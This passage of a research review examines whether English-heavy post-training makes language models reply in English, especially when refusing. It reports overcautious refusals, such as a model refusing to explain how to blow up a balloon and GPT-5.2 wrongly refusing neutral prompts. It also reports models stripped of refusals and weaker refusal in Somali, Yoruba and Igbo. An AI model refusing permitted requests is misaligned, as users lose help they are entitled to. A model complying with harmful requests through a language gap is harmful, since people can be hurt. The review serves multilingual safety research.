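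Most companies publish too little to settle the question. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied some of the same criteria to 41 releases of open-weight models, and only two met the criterion for disclosing the languages in the pretraining data. Llama 2 had met it, but Llama 3.1 did not. The audit did not cover post-training.

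*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reports that companies don't even publish complete lists of the languages they support. Asking the models doesn't give a reliable list either. When the researchers asked Llama 4 Maverick which languages it supports, using 20 different wordings, it listed anywhere from 1 to 183.

Researchers can estimate the mix of languages in undisclosed pretraining data. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) does this from the tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary from a sample of text, adding the most frequent combinations of characters first, so the order of the vocabulary gives clues about the languages in the sample. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) instead has each model generate 100,000 texts and counts the languages in them. By that estimate, English makes up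 a much larger share of the pretraining data of widely used open models than of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Neither method reveals the post-training mixture, and the mixture at one stage doesn't reliably predict the mixture at the next. *Data Mixture Inference* estimates that when Meta extended an existing vocabulary for Llama 3, 48.5% of the text used to create the new entries was in languages other than English. Multilingual data made up 3% of the instruction data for Llama 3.1.

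A model's behavior isn't a reliable guide to its training data either. Llama 3.1 was trained on very few multilingual examples but did as well on the Language Confusion Benchmark as GPT-4o, which scored 98.9%, so a high score doesn't show that the data was balanced. gpt-oss-20b's English refusals to German requests may mean that OpenAI trained it to refuse mostly in English, but it would be circular to infer the English data from the switching and then use that data to explain the switching.

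The premise holds as long as more than half of a company's data is in English, even if the data is less lopsided than Meta's. Meta would have had to raise the multilingual share of its instruction data about seventeenfold to reach half. The premise is therefore probably true of most assistants' instruction and preference data, although Meta's figures are from 2024 and don't cover reinforcement learning, since Meta chose DPO instead. The open collections suggest the same is true of safety data, but no company's figures confirm it.

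## Does training in English cause the switching?

The second premise is that English-heavy post-training makes a model switch to English more often. The best controlled experiment supports this for training entirely in English, but in that experiment a modest share of examples in other languages nearly eliminated the problem. Reinforcement learning can also move a model's written reasoning into English, even when every training prompt is in another language.

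### Two rules that fit the same examples

The probability that a model gives a particular answer is the product of two factors. For an answer in language l,

P(answer | prompt) = P(l | prompt) × P(wording | l, prompt).

The first factor is the probability that the model writes in language l, and the second is the probability of that exact wording if it does. A model that can write excellent German may still rarely answer in it because the first factor is low.

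A test in *Language-Aware Token Boosting* suggests that some models can write in the user's language but don't choose it by default. Llama 3 8B Instruct was asked to summarize news articles in eight languages. When prompts in Russian didn't name a language, 92.5% of the summaries were in the wrong one, compared with 2.9% when the prompts specified Russian. For Thai, the rate fell from 99.4% to 2.3%. Korean was a partial exception, with 27.3% of summaries still in the wrong language when the prompt named it.

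Instruction tuning makes the example answers more probable by reducing the loss, which is −log P(answer | prompt). The probability of an answer is the probability of its language times the probability of its wording given that language, so the loss is the sum of a language part and a wording part. Suppose every example pairs an English request with an English answer. A model could fit these examples by following the rule "answer in English" or the rule "answer in the user's language". Under either rule, the probability of English is close to 1 on every example, so the language part of the loss is close to zero. The data therefore doesn't favor either rule, and the two lead to different answers only when a user writes in another language, such as German.

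A German request with a German answer does distinguish between the two rules. If the model gives German a probability of 1% after a German request, the language part of the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If it gives German 99%, that part is about 0.01. Training pushes strongly toward the second rule until the model has learned it, then the push fades. This could be why a few percent of multilingual examples were enough for Llama 3.1.

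However, the argument explains only why English-only data would fail to prevent switching, not why they would cause it. A base model that continues German text in German already tends to follow the second rule, and no English example contradicts that rule. One possible cause is that training on English answers makes English openings such as "Here is" more likely after a request in any language. Experiments are needed to measure how much this happens.

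*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) reports results that bear on the two rules, using languages other than English. The models in the study write out their reasoning before giving an answer. In some training runs, a correct answer earned a bonus if the reasoning was in the language of the prompt. When all the prompts were in Thai, for example, "reason in Thai" and "reason in the user's language" would earn the same bonus. When tested in languages that the training had not included, these models wrote on average 51.0% of their reasoning in the training language, 35.0% in the language of the new prompt and 9.0% in English, which puts them somewhere between the two rules. Models trained on eleven languages at once consistently matched the language of the prompt, even when the training had left that language out.

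That is good evidence that training in one language doesn't determine which rule a model learns, while training in several does. But the evidence comes from reinforcement learning and concerns the language of reasoning, so it can't replace a test of ordinary instruction tuning.

### The same models before and after tuning

Marchisio and colleagues ran the monolingual part of their benchmark on four models before and after post-training. The table gives line-level pass rates in percent for the six languages they highlight (Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese) and for all fifteen.

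| Model | Six languages, base | Six languages, tuned | All fifteen, base | All fifteen, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 | 97.5 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 | 94.8 | 46.0 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 | 86.3 | 98.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 99.2 |

The six-language figures overstate the overall damage to Llama because they leave out the languages in which the tuned models did well. Llama 3's score rose slightly in Spanish, from 96.6% to 98.3%. But it fell from 96.9% to 31.0% in German, so the damage was not limited to languages with non-Latin scripts.

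These comparisons weaken two other explanations for the switching, English-heavy pretraining and poor ability in the user's language. If either were right, the Llama base models should have answered in English too, and they hardly ever did. Something in Meta's post-training caused the change. Post-training doesn't always do this, since Cohere's had the opposite effect on the Command models.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the share of English in the data, because Meta and Cohere used different data, methods and base models, and any of these might matter. Marchisio and colleagues also infer that Meta's instruction tuning was English-centric partly from the scores that this tuning is supposed to explain.

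Command R's base version failed on about one prompt in seven, but it often translated an instruction instead of carrying it out. The failure rate therefore probably overstates any tendency toward English that was there from the start. When each prompt was preceded by five worked examples, none of them in the language being tested, the pass rate rose to 99.0%. The examples made the task clear, and they may also have shown that an answer should be in the language of the question. The base version of Command R+ is larger than that of Command R and scored lower, so the failures were not a sign of a weak model.

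### The Command R experiments

To test the effect of English data more directly, Marchisio and colleagues trained several versions of the Command R base model. They trained one on publicly available English-only instruction data, then on English-only preference data. For another, they added multilingual examples, mostly machine-translated. English made up 90% of that version's instruction data and half of its preference data.

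The next table gives the results in percent. The first two columns are for monolingual prompts, and the last is for English prompts that name another language.

| Version of Command R | Line-level pass rate | Word-level pass rate | Line-level pass rate, language named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 |
| English instruction tuning | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 |
| English instruction and preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
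| Multilingual instruction tuning | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 |
| Multilingual instruction and preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 |

English instruction tuning lowered the line-level score by 8.4 points, and English preference tuning lowered it by another 3.5. When 10% of the instruction data was in other languages, the score rose to 98.3% instead. The model did worse after English-only tuning than it did beforehand or after multilingual tuning, so both versions of the premise hold here.

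The score fell by 8.4 points on average, but the changes in some languages were much larger. Of the fourteen languages other than English, the score fell in eight and rose in six. It fell from 94.9% to 54.1% in Arabic, and by 26 to 28 points in Japanese, Korean, Russian and Turkish. It rose from 74.0% to 96.0% in Italian, from 72.2% to 89.0% in Indonesian and from 68.1% to 82.0% in Chinese, the three languages in which the base model had done worst.

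A likely reason is that English tuning taught the model to carry out instructions rather than translate them, but also made English answers more likely. The first effect would help most in languages where that failure had been common. If so, comparing the English-tuned version with the base model understates the harm. Comparing it with the multilingual version is fairer, since both had learned to follow instructions. The English-tuned version scores 20.5 points lower on average, with 54.1% against 99.7% in Arabic and 59.6% against 100% in Hindi. The multilingual version had more training data overall, but that alone seems unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

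Stray words became more common after preference tuning. With English data, the average word-level score fell from 96.2% to 90.9%, and the Russian score fell from 100% to 89.6%. The average also fell with multilingual data, from 95.5% to 93.4%, so English-only data can't fully explain the problem.

Marchisio and colleagues offer an explanation, based on other research into direct preference optimization, that they present only as plausible and worth exploring. This kind of training can lower the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the dispreferred one. If common English words in the training examples become less likely, rarer words become relatively more likely, and some of these may be in the wrong language. The researchers don't discuss a difficulty with this explanation. In the languages where they report this score, the test counts English dictionary words, and making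 common English words less likely ought to reduce their number.

#### How much of the switching this explains

One objection is that the effect of English-only tuning is too small. In the six highlighted languages, English instruction and preference tuning lowered Command R's score by 21 points, from 85.9% to 65.0%, while Llama 2 lost 92.5 points and Llama 3 lost 82.6. Over all fifteen languages, Command R lost about 12 points and each Llama model about 49. In both comparisons, the experiment reproduced about a quarter of the Llama models' drop.

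The base model's failures to follow instructions account for part of the difference. The English-only version of Command R scored about 25 points below the fully multilingual one, half of what the Llama models lost. The rest could be due to the amount of training, the methods or the base model, none of which Marchisio and colleagues varied. So the experiment shows that English-only tuning can cause switching, but not that it causes all of the switching in Llama.

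A second objection is that English-only tuning helped on prompts that name a language, raising the score from 1.1% to 78.3%. The multilingual version did no better after instruction tuning. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that learning to follow English instructions is what matters in this part of the benchmark, because all the prompts are in English. The result rules out a strong form of the premise, that English tuning teaches a model always to answer in English. Such a model would have failed nearly all of these prompts. The English-tuned model seems to have learned to answer in English by default, but an explicit request for another language usually overrides this. The Russian summaries by Llama 3 8B fit the same description.

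Current models also tend to comply when a user explicitly asks for a language. Mukherjee and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models for short stories and for language lessons written as conversations, across 203 languages. Most of the output was in the requested language. In longer texts, the models performed about equally well in languages with plenty of data and differed mainly in those with the least. The premise therefore matters most when users only imply the language by writing in it, as they usually do.

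### The 220-run study

Dhaliwal and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments that provides less direct evidence about the premise. It consisted of 220 instruction-tuning runs, one for each combination of 22 language mixtures, five small base models from Alibaba and Google, and two tasks. The tasks were solving arithmetic word problems and writing API calls, which are commands that make software do something, such as change a registration. The mixtures contained one to ten languages. Each language contributed its own version of the same examples, so adding a language never reduced the amount of English.

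Training in English and one other language usually led to higher accuracy than training in English only. The table gives the median change in percentage points.

| Language of the test | API calls | Arithmetic | Runs in which the bilingual model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | +9.27 | +8.4 | 87.5% |
| A third language | +3.38 | +1.6 | 74.4% |
| English | +0.88 | +3.4 | 75.0% |

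Adding more languages generally improved the results further or left them unchanged. The clear exception was the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which got slightly worse at API calls once there were more than four or five languages.

None of these figures measures switching. In the arithmetic task, a program extracted the final number and checked whether it was right, so a Swahili problem solved entirely in English would count as a success. The bilingual models also had twice as many training examples as the English-only ones, although the additional examples were translations. Still, in three out of four comparisons, the English-only models performed no better in English than the bilingual ones. This undermines a practical reason for training only in English, which is that a developer might accept some switching in exchange for better performance in English.

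### Reinforcement learning without English examples

The explanation so far depends on the language of the example answers, but reinforcement learning needs no example answers. For subjects such as mathematics, a program can check whether the model's result is correct. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering.

Many of these developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each receives a reward r. The algorithm then calculates the advantage of each answer:

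A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a Korean problem, 12 in Korean and 4 in English. Three of the Korean answers and three of the English ones are correct and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The average advantage is 0.77 for the English answers and −0.26 for the Korean ones. The next update will make English answers more likely, although the prompt was in Korean and the reward did not depend on language. English answers then become more common in later groups, which gives the algorithm more of them to reinforce.

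*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes this drift in experiments with three small models. The researchers translated school arithmetic problems into five languages and trained each model in one language at a time. When Llama 3.2 3B trained on the Ukrainian problems, the share of Ukrainian words in its test answers fell from 82.9% to 0.3%, and its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. Most of the change happened between training steps 100 and 250.

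The drift varied widely between models. OLMo 2, a one-billion-parameter model trained mostly on English, stopped using all five languages. Of the two multilingual models, Llama stopped using only Ukrainian, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 stopped using only Thai. Both retained Chinese and Japanese almost completely. It is unclear why the two models lost different languages, but chance may play a part, since early success in English tends to reinforce itself.

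Qwen also switched out of Korean more when its training included harder problems. After 2,000 steps of training on Korean arithmetic problems, 94.0% of the words in its answers to such problems were still Korean. When the researchers added harder problems to the training, the figure was 14.5%. The harder training also raised accuracy on a set of competition-style problems from 27.1% to 46.7%. The switching occurred outside mathematics as well. On Korean general-knowledge questions, the share of Korean words was 71.6% after the easier training and 23.4% after the harder training.

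The language of post-training data alone doesn't easily explain these results, because the models drifted into English while training on prompts that contained no English. The researchers attribute the drift to the dominance of English in pretraining. Their experiments can't confirm this, because all three models had already been instruction-tuned, which may have made them better at reasoning in English than in Ukrainian.

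A model that skipped instruction tuning provides clearer evidence. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. DeepSeek suspects this happened because the base model's training data was mostly in those two languages. The prompts also contained English, since an English instruction preceded each question.

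Post-training as a whole can still have a large effect on the language of reasoning. Dobler and colleagues found that the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models regularly reasoned in the language of the prompt. They could run the same experiment on Alibaba's post-trained versions in only a few languages, because in the others fewer than 2.5% of the initial attempts were in the prompt's language. They could use Chinese for most of these models, and German and Russian for the 8-billion-parameter one. Like the Llama comparison, this points to post-training but doesn't show which part of it was responsible.

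Models sometimes switch to Chinese instead of English. In *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), Qi, Chen and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and told it which language to reason in. When both the question and the requested language were French, the model reasoned in English about 97% of the time. When both were Japanese, it reasoned in Chinese 80% of the time and in Japanese only 9%. English and Chinese are the most common languages in its training data, so the same mechanism could cause it to switch to either.

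### What reasoning in the user's language costs

If reinforcement learning favors English because English reasoning is more often correct, then keeping a model to the user's language should reduce its accuracy. Developers can do this by adding a reward for language. For the later R1 model, *DeepSeek-R1* defines the reward as

R = number of words in the target language / total number of words in the reasoning.

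DeepSeek added R directly to the other rewards and reports that performance declined slightly. It accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, reports that the makers of the reasoning models Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 also use such a reward, mainly to stop their models from mixing languages.

Qi and colleagues measured the trade-off without retraining the model. They wrote the first sentence of its reasoning themselves, in the user's language, stating that the reasoning would be in that language, and the model usually continued in it. The table gives the results for the 32-billion-parameter model, in percent, averaged over eleven languages.

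| Questions | Reasoning in requested language, instruction only | Accuracy | Reasoning in requested language, with opening sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 46.3 | 25.5 | 97.9 | 17.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.3 | 40.3 | 96.6 | 33.4 |
| MGSM (school arithmetic) | 94.0 | 70.2 | 98.8 | 71.7 |

With the opening sentence, this model got a third fewer competition problems right, but it did no worse on school arithmetic, where it already reasoned mostly in the requested language. It switched out of the user's language on the problems where switching improved its accuracy. The researchers also trained a smaller model on 100 or 250 examples of reasoning in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The smaller model then reasoned in the user's language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

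More training appears to reduce the accuracy models lose by reasoning in the user's language instead of English. Dobler and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train nine models of up to 8 billion parameters in eleven languages, giving a bonus either for reasoning in English or for reasoning in the language of the prompt. With the second bonus, 94.9% of the reasoning in the languages used for training was in the prompt's language. The models with the English bonus were more accurate by only 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) likewise found that a reward for matching the user's language lowered accuracy mostly in languages with little training data.

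The smaller gap may be partly due to which cases Dobler and colleagues could compare. They had to leave out combinations of model and language in which the model almost never used the language to begin with, since a reward can't reinforce something that never occurs. Those may well be the cases with the largest gaps. Some of the remaining cases also had large gaps. Google's smallest Gemma model scored more than ten points higher on easy mathematics in several languages when it reasoned in English.

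### From the reasoning to the answer

Users may not mind if a model reasons in English, as long as it answers in the right language, especially since many products don't show the reasoning in full. Developers can also reward the language of the reasoning and the language of the answer separately. *Think Natively* (2025), for instance, describes a reward that requires both to be in the user's language.

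But a switch to English in the reasoning can carry over into the answer. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 may both reason and respond in English when a question is in neither English nor Chinese. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on tasks of increasing difficulty in eight languages. As the tasks became harder, the non-reasoning models kept answering in the right language, while the reasoning models did so less often. In a further test, two small reasoning models could reason in any language but had to give the final answer in the one requested. On the hardest tasks, one model fell below 90% consistency in six of the eight languages and the other in seven. English remained highly consistent, and the weakest languages included French as well as Swahili and Telugu.

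Medical questions provide more extreme examples. *CURE-Med* (2026) scores the correctness of an answer separately from its language. OpenBioLLM-Llama3-8B, an open medical model, answered 36.6% of questions correctly but only 1.5% in the language of the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model of 2025, answered in the right language about 2% of the time in Amharic and Yoruba. The study doesn't establish whether reinforcement learning, English instruction data or weakness in these languages caused the switching.

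The difficulty of the question appears to trigger the switch in the reasoning models. A Telugu speaker who asks a hard mathematics question may get an answer in English even though the model has nothing to refuse and no mistake to correct. A fair test of the third premise therefore has to include ordinary requests of equal difficulty for comparison.

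## Do refusals, corrections and hedges come out in English?

The third premise is that switches to English occur mostly in refusals, corrections and hedges. Most of the evidence concerns refusals, and the results vary by model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refuses almost entirely in English, while a large Llama model trained only on English refusals still refused Slovak requests in Slovak. The evidence on hedges is indirect, and nobody appears to have measured the language of corrections.

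### Training two Llama models to refuse

The fullest experiment is by Krasnodębska and colleagues, who built RefusEU, a dataset covering English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. A language model wrote the harmful requests, which concern 14 kinds of crime and abuse and often use a set style, such as slang or role play. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a refusal to each request, with instructions to use the language of the request and explain why it was unsafe. A version of Llama that no longer refused wrote a harmful answer to each. Software then discarded answers in the wrong language. One researcher checked 100 examples per language using machine translation and found that every preferred answer was a refusal.

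To study how models learn to refuse, the researchers started with two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that other developers had modified to stop refusing requests. They used DPO to train a separate version of each model on each of four language mixtures, then gave every version 1,400 new requests in each language. They measured the share of replies in the language of the request (language consistency) and the share that were harmful. The table gives both as percentages, averaged over the eleven languages other than English.

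| Refusals used in training | Examples | 8B: consistency | 8B: harmful | 70B: consistency | 70B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before retraining) | – | 90.1 | 58.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 65.3 | 2.7 | 99.9 | 5.6 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 79.1 | 3.4 | 99.9 | 3.1 |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 65.6 | 3.7 | 98.5 | 0.5 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 67.4 | 2.1 | 99.9 | 2.0 |

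Training the 8B model on the English examples alone cut harmful answers from 58.0% to 2.7%. But the share of replies in the language of the request fell from 88.1% to 44.6% for German, from 82.1% to 40.8% for Czech, from 73.8% to 23.4% for Slovak and from 87.1% to 43.7% for Slovenian. Of the replies to Slovak requests, 76.6% were not in Slovak and only 3.6% were harmful, so at least 73% were harmless replies in another language, which a test that measured only safety would count as successes. Most of these replies were presumably refusals.

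The 70B model learned from the same English examples and kept to the user's language almost every time. Its lowest score was 99.4%, in Slovak. It refused less reliably in some languages, giving harmful answers to 13.5% of Slovak requests and 19.8% of Slovenian ones, but when it did refuse a Slovenian request, it did so in Slovenian. English training examples therefore don't have to produce English refusals.

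The other training mixtures give more reason to doubt that the English examples caused the drop in consistency. Training on English alone, on all twelve languages, or on the eleven other than English lowered the 8B model's consistency by about the same amount. After training on all twelve, it answered only 22.3% of French requests in French, down from 97.9%, although a twelfth of the training examples were French. The 70B model's one clear drop, to 86.1% in Italian, also came after training on all twelve.

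### Why German refusals did not keep the model in German

The mixtures differ in size as well as language. The largest had twelve times as many examples as the English-only set, and the extra training might have cancelled out any benefit from the extra languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, which removes the difference in size. The next table gives that model's language consistency in percent.

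| Language of the request | Before retraining | Trained on English refusals only | Trained on refusals in the same language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 88.1 | 44.6 | 17.0 |
| Italian | 98.6 | 84.1 | 99.8 |
| French | 97.9 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| Spanish | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 |
| Portuguese | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Polish | 91.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| Czech | 82.1 | 40.8 | 46.1 |
| Slovak | 73.8 | 23.4 | 48.1 |
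| Slovenian | 87.1 | 43.7 | 74.6 |
| Lithuanian | 90.0 | 57.7 | 57.1 |
| Latvian | 82.4 | 53.2 | 51.7 |
| Average | 90.1 | 65.3 | 69.6 |

Refusals in the user's own language helped a great deal in Slovenian and Slovak and somewhat in Italian, but hardly at all in most other languages. In German they did more harm than English refusals. Replacing English examples with ones in the right language raised consistency by only about four points on average.

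A property of DPO may explain why German examples gave so little protection. For a preferred answer p and a dispreferred answer d, the method increases

[log P(p) − log P₀(p)] − [log P(d) − log P₀(d)],

where P₀ is the probability before tuning. Each log-probability is again the sum of a language part and a wording part. When both answers are in German, the language part is the same in log P(p) and log P(d), so it cancels out. The pair teaches the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful answer but gives it no direct reason to write in German. Instruction tuning on the same refusal would give it one, because its loss includes the language part.

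This explains the lack of protection, but not the fall in consistency. The model evidently didn't just copy the language of its new examples, because it answered at least 99.8% of English requests in English whichever language the refusals were in. It may already have tended to refuse in English, which became noticeable once it refused more often. Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B shows no such tendency, with at least 98.6% of its replies in the language of the request. However, the paper's download link for the 8B starting point leads to NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, so other developers may have changed more than its refusals. That would also make it hard to attribute the difference between the 8B and 70B results to size.

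The scores also don't show which language the model switched to. A Czech reply to a Slovak request counts as a failure, just as an English one does, and Czech and Slovak are similar enough for software to confuse them.

### gpt-oss-20b and other released models

Krasnodębska and colleagues sent the same requests to the developers' released versions of seven models. gpt-oss-20b hardly ever answered German requests in German, and it still matched the language of the request only 1.8% of the time in Spanish, 4.8% in French and Italian, and 8.0% in Portuguese. Fewer than 2% of its replies in any language were harmful, and its usual reply was the same one-sentence English apology.

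Weakness in the user's language can't explain this pattern, because gpt-oss-20b switched more in languages with more available text. Its consistency averaged 4.0% in the five high-resource languages other than English and 14.2% in the six lower-resource ones. The highest score was 23.6%, in Czech.

No other model came close to this. Both Llama 3.1 models almost always replied in the language of the request. One of the two Qwen2.5 models did so only 78.7% of the time in Polish and 85.0% in Slovak, but otherwise both stayed above 96%. The rate was 60.4% for Mistral Small in Slovenian and 77.7% for Mistral Nemo in Latvian. Mistral Nemo also gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the Latvian requests, so its rate includes many replies that were not refusals.

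In three models tested in eight languages, refusals also usually opened in the language of the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, compared replies to harmful and harmless prompts and listed the first tokens that distinguish refusals for each model and language. German refusals typically open with "Ich", and Chinese ones with the Chinese word for "I". Of the 21 entries for languages other than English, 20 are in the language of the prompt. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, whose typical refusal opens with the English "I".

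That exception is based on few refusals, since the model complied with 82.9% of harmful Yoruba prompts. The list also contains fragments of words, so the "I" could in principle be the start of a Yoruba word. If it is English, the model refuses Yoruba speakers in English even though it refuses German speakers in German. Here, unlike with gpt-oss-20b, weakness in the language could be the reason.

Even the results for gpt-oss-20b don't show that the model switches to English more often when it refuses than when it helps, which the premise requires. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave their Llama models 50 ordinary tasks per language, such as writing a polite request, but a judge model scored the replies for fluency and correctness, not for which language they were in.

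### Are short refusals learned as fixed strings?

gpt-oss-20b may refuse in English because it learned one sentence as a unit. An ordinary answer depends on the request at every step, since a recipe and an explanation of the Gini index have few words in common. A stock refusal is the same whatever the request. If thousands of training examples about fraud, weapons and malware all end in the same sentence, the model can learn to produce that sentence whenever it refuses, without using anything else in the prompt, including its language. The first token then settles both the language and the wording.

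OpenAI's published rule that most refusals should be a single sentence would encourage models to rely on a stored sentence. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six companies against OpenAI's rules and found that most, except the GPT models, did poorly on this one. Claude models tended to write long refusals with commentary. gpt-oss-20b was not among the 16, but its refusals fit the OpenAI style closely. A model that varies its refusals more could rely less on a stored sentence.

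Experiments suggest that stock refusals affect what a model learns. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and an explanation, then trained base models on different combinations of the two, with the same harmful requests each time. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% of a set of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests when its training refusals opened with the stock statement, and with 71% when they contained only the explanation. Both versions complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one standard test. The version trained on the stock statement refused, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. Kim and Kim conclude that stock statements lead models to react to superficial features of a request.

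This supports only part of the fixed-string explanation, because the experiment was entirely in English. If the words "blow up" trigger a model's refusals, it should refuse less often in German, where those words are missing. But gpt-oss-20b recognizes harmful requests in German and declines them in English. The fixed-string explanation therefore requires the decision to refuse to carry over between languages while the wording stays in English. It is plausible that the decision carries over, since Wang and colleagues found that refusals have a similar internal representation across languages.

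Other evidence counts against a single stored sentence as a general explanation. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), English refusals began with "I cannot", but Farsi ones began with an explanation and often never stated the refusal outright. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* classified 3,200 replies that 16 recent models gave to harmful requests, and found that most of the models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which a stock apology does not do. The refusals in RefusEU also explained what was wrong with each request, yet the 8B model switched away from the user's language after training on them. Stock sentences therefore can't be the only cause of the switching.

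A direct test would be to train two copies of a model to refuse the same requests in English, one using the same sentence every time and the other using refusals worded for each request. If the fixed-string explanation is right, the first copy should refuse German requests in English more often. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but Kim and Kim's datasets would be a good starting point.

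### Missing refusals and replies that blame the language

A model that learned to refuse in English may fail to refuse in another language. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four open models 100 prompts in English and Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused all of the English prompts but only 7% of the Somali ones. Gemma 2 9B, the most consistent of the four, refused all of the English prompts and 60% of the Somali ones. Newer commercial models can show the same gap. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 169 neutral prompts about social groups in English but none of their Swahili equivalents.

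According to the original argument, a refusal learned in English comes out in English. In these cases the model doesn't refuse, which also suggests that refusal is tied to English but doesn't produce a switch. Anyone who counts English refusals to Somali or Yoruba prompts will therefore find few refusals in any language.

Replies in which a model says it cannot read the user's language should be counted separately from refusals and hedges. They look like refusals because they are often in English and contain an apology, and like hedges because the model disclaims competence. But the model may simply be weak in the language, which is one of the rival explanations. *CaLMQA* (2024) asked seven models questions in 23 languages. Among Mixtral 8x22B's replies to questions in low-resource languages, 31.5% contained words such as "sorry" or "understand", typically because the model said it could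 not understand the language. None of its replies in high-resource languages contained such words.

Llama 3 70B is a less clear case. It gave 78.6% of its answers in the wrong language, and 37.9% named the user's language in English, as in "I see you're speaking in Balochi!" It could evidently identify many of the languages but replied in English anyway. Apologetic words appeared in 10.5% of its answers to questions in high-resource languages and 14.7% in low-resource ones, so weakness in the language is at most part of the reason.

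*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) separates refusals from other failures. The tested models received harmful requests along with a web page they could choose to open. In one version, the request was in English but the model had to answer in the language of the page. When the page was in Igbo, an automated check classified only 8.9% of four small models' harmless replies as real refusals. In another 19.3%, the model declined because of the language, and 69.6% were unusable. For four commercial models, 81.3% were real refusals, and in 9.3% the model declined because of the language.

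Replies in African languages can also be too garbled to be either helpful or harmful. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that models often failed to help with harmful requests because their replies were so poorly written. On a 0–100 scale of linguistic quality, gpt-oss-20b averaged 6.4 across ten African languages and 53.7 in English. Some of that difference might come from the model refusing African-language requests in English, but we can't tell from the score alone.

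The experiments with web pages also show that models often use English when they comply. When the request was in Igbo or Swahili and the page was in English, 71.0% of the small models' replies after opening the page were in English, and about 53% were harmful. These shares add up to 124%, so at least about 24% of the replies were both harmful and in English. The English page may have encouraged this. A researcher who looked only at the refusals would find plenty of English and might wrongly conclude that refusing caused the switch to English.

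### Hedges and corrections

The closest thing to a measurement of hedges comes from a study of Swiss criminal rulings. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to translate or summarize passages from the rulings. Most of the passages described sexual offenses. Some models did the task but added a warning that the material was disturbing. The table gives the percentage of translations with such a warning, by target language.

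| Model | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.7 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 12.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 3.9 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.4 | 23.4 | 20.2 | 41.2 |

Apertus and Gemma added warnings far more often when writing in English. Llama added them only slightly more often in English than in German. Wuhrmann and colleagues take such differences as a sign that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages. The other two models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B, added no warnings.

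This shows that a model is more likely to add a warning when it is already writing English. The premise is the reverse, that a model is more likely to write English when it adds a warning. The counts don't show which language the warnings were in. A content warning also isn't quite a hedge, because it doesn't limit a claim or disclaim competence.

Hedges are rare in refusals, so studies of refusals can't supply the missing evidence on hedges. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports a close reading of 77 refusals that found no softening phrases such as "I don't think I can". Statements such as "I am just an AI" do occur in refusals, but there seem to be no counts of how often they come out in English when the user wrote in another language.

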